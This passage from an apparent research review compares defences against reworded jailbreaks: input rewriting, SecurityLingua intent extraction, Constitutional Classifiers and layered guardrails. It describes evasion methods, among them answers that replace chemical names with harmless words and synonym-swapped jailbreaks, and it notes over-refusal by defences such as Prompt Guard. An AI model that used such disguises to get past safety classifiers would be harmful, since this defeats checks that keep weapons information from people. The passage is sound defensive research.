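For example, if r were 60% and c were 95% (invented numbers), accuracy would be 57%. That would be an improvement for a main model that scores 40% alone, but a decline for one that scores 65%.

Using the same model to paraphrase a sentence and then answer questions about it is unlikely to help much, since models tend to fail at both tasks on the same sentences. Simple checks on the paraphrase won't catch the error. Amouyal and colleagues checked that each paraphrase had two sentences and that the verb ("hunted") appeared in only one, and they kept only models that nearly always passed. Those models still often put the deer in the wrong sentence.

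A stronger rewriter, or one that reasons before rewriting, should do better. Giving the main model both the original sentence and the rewrite would at least keep the original wording available if the rewrite is wrong. A prompt writer who knows the intended meaning can simply add the missing comma.

### Extracting the intent

Intent extraction keeps the original prompt and adds a short statement of what the user seems to want. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier to pick out the words that express the underlying request. The classifier keeps each word whose estimated probability of belonging to the request is above 0.5. *SecurityLingua* then puts these words in the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) as a description of what the user wants.

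The researchers trained the classifier on 221,000 prompts, just over half of them harmless. They tested the method, also called SecurityLingua, against four kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. The method lowered the average attack success rate from 35% to about 1%. For PAIR, the attack most like ordinary rewording, the rate fell from 34% to 2% on GPT-4 and from 71% to 0% on GPT-3.5. The method added about 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt, while Erase-and-check, which tests many shortened copies of a prompt, added about 9,000 tokens.

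SecurityLingua also caused no refusals on four ordinary benchmarks, and GPT-4's average score rose from 69.7 to 72.0. The lack of refusals is weak evidence that it avoids excess refusals, because few questions in mathematics or science look harmful. Intention Analysis, which prompts the model itself to identify the intent, also caused no refusals on those benchmarks, yet it raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 8% to 32% in the comparison by Mia and colleagues. SecurityLingua should also be tested on XSTest and on newer models.

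It may also work less well on the kinds of wording that cause trouble elsewhere. The classifier can only delete words, so it can't translate a metaphor into plain language. It could also reduce the deer sentence to "man hunted deer", which is the wrong reading, although the main model would still have the full sentence to compare it with.

### Checking requests and answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, one to check a model's inputs and the other to check its outputs. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and another model uses it to generate training examples. They then paraphrase the examples, translate them and disguise them as jailbreaks, so the classifiers learn from many wordings of the same content. The output classifier reassesses the answer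 after every token and can stop it partway through.

In automated tests of requests about chemical weapons, the model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts. Anthropic, which developed the system, reports that 4.4% of attempts succeeded with the classifiers in place. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

Output classifiers, which check a model's answer, should be less sensitive to wording than input classifiers, which check the request. An input classifier has to recognise the harm whether the request is phrased as a command or as a hypothetical question. If the model interprets both as the same request, its answers will contain much the same information, so an output classifier only has to recognise the harm in that information.

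This advantage disappears when the request also controls the wording of the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model replaced the names of chemicals with harmless words, so anyone who saw only the answer could miss its meaning. The paper's "exchange classifier" therefore reads the answer together with the request. Disguising an answer can also make it less useful. On a set of hard science questions, two attacks that used disguised answers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

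The next version used less computation because a small classifier checked all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe of the main model's internal states, which takes almost no computation to run. People tried to break each system for a reward. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

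| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic, the new generation adds about 1% to the computation required. The improvement in safety is less certain than the saving in computation. The new generation had only one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but the first system's rate would predict only about four, so the difference could be luck. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of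 traffic. These rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic refused by mistake.

Classifiers can also fail by blocking too much. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, a defence called Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak but also rejected every harmless question. Revising a model's answers can also make it less safe. Aligner, which does this with a separate model, raised the success rate of plain harmful prompts on Llama from 2.5% to 23.8%, perhaps by turning some refusals into answers. When a model acts as an agent, a check on its final answer may come too late. Under an attack on an agent's planning, one defence reduced harmful final answers to zero, but 94% of the plans remained unsafe.

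Layers of defense can partly make up for each other's sensitivity to wording. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that first compares each prompt with known jailbreaks. The researchers replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms so that they would no longer resemble known ones. Of these, 232 got past the comparison, 48 also got past a second check, and 20 (1.4% of the total) worked on the main model. Without the rewording, 4.9% had worked. The researchers suggest that rewording weakened the jailbreaks, but 8.6% of the 232 that passed the comparison worked, so whether rewording seems to lower the success rate depends on which prompts one counts. Swapping synonyms also leaves the grammar unchanged, so the test doesn't show how the system handles a command rephrased as a question.

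### Testing with matched wordings

The headline rates don't show whether these defences work equally well on every grammatical form. Finding out requires two kinds of matched test, one for each condition of robustness.

One kind varies the syntax while keeping the meaning fixed, as in the eight versions of each request that Klerings and colleagues used. The other varies the meaning within the same syntax. For refusals, this means pairing a harmful request with a harmless one in the same grammatical form. For comprehension, it could mean asking both "Did Anna dress the baby?" and "Did Anna dress herself?" about the same garden-path sentence. The correct answers are "no" and "yes", so a model that always says "no" would get the second question wrong.

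The following numbers are invented to illustrate why the forms need separate scores. Suppose a developer tests 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, each in four forms:

| Form (illustrative numbers) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 1 | 20 |
| Present question | 12 | 12 |
| Past question | 15 | 11 |
| Hypothetical | 60 | 4 |

A test that used only commands would report an attack success rate of 1% and miss the failure on hypotheticals entirely. Adding a few hypotheticals would barely reveal it. If 95% of the test requests were commands and 5% were hypotheticals, the average would be

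0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 4%

Even an equal mixture of the four forms gives 22%, far below the 60% an attacker can get by picking the best form. The last column matters too, because a developer who looked only at harmful requests might fix the model's handling of hypotheticals by making it refuse far more requests of every kind.

A developer who reports the worst form should check that it didn't come out worst by chance. Klerings and colleagues did this by resampling their requests 10,000 times and picking the worst form in each sample.

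### Comprehension, refusal or both?

Researchers have mostly tested each remedy on only one of the two problems:

| Remedy | Comprehension of difficult sentences | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the input | Indirectly: models paraphrased garden paths, but no second model used the results | Yes |
| Extracting the intent | No, only ordinary benchmarks | Yes |
| Input and output classifiers | No | Yes |
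| More thinking | Yes | Reasoning models failed on past-tense requests, but without a comparison of more and less thinking |
| Safety training in varied forms | No, only ordinary benchmarks | Yes |
| Asking for clarification | Yes, for ambiguous requests | No |

No published study appears to have tested any of these remedies on both garden-path comprehension and the refusal of reworded requests. Safety classifiers probably would not improve comprehension, because they look for harm and would let through a wrong but harmless answer such as "Yes, the man hunted the deer."

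Rewriting is the easiest remedy to test on both kinds of input. Researchers could run the same rewriter on garden-path sentences and on the eight forms of each request, then check the rewrites for errors before passing them to the main model. This check would separate the rewriter's misreadings from the main model's failures to refuse.
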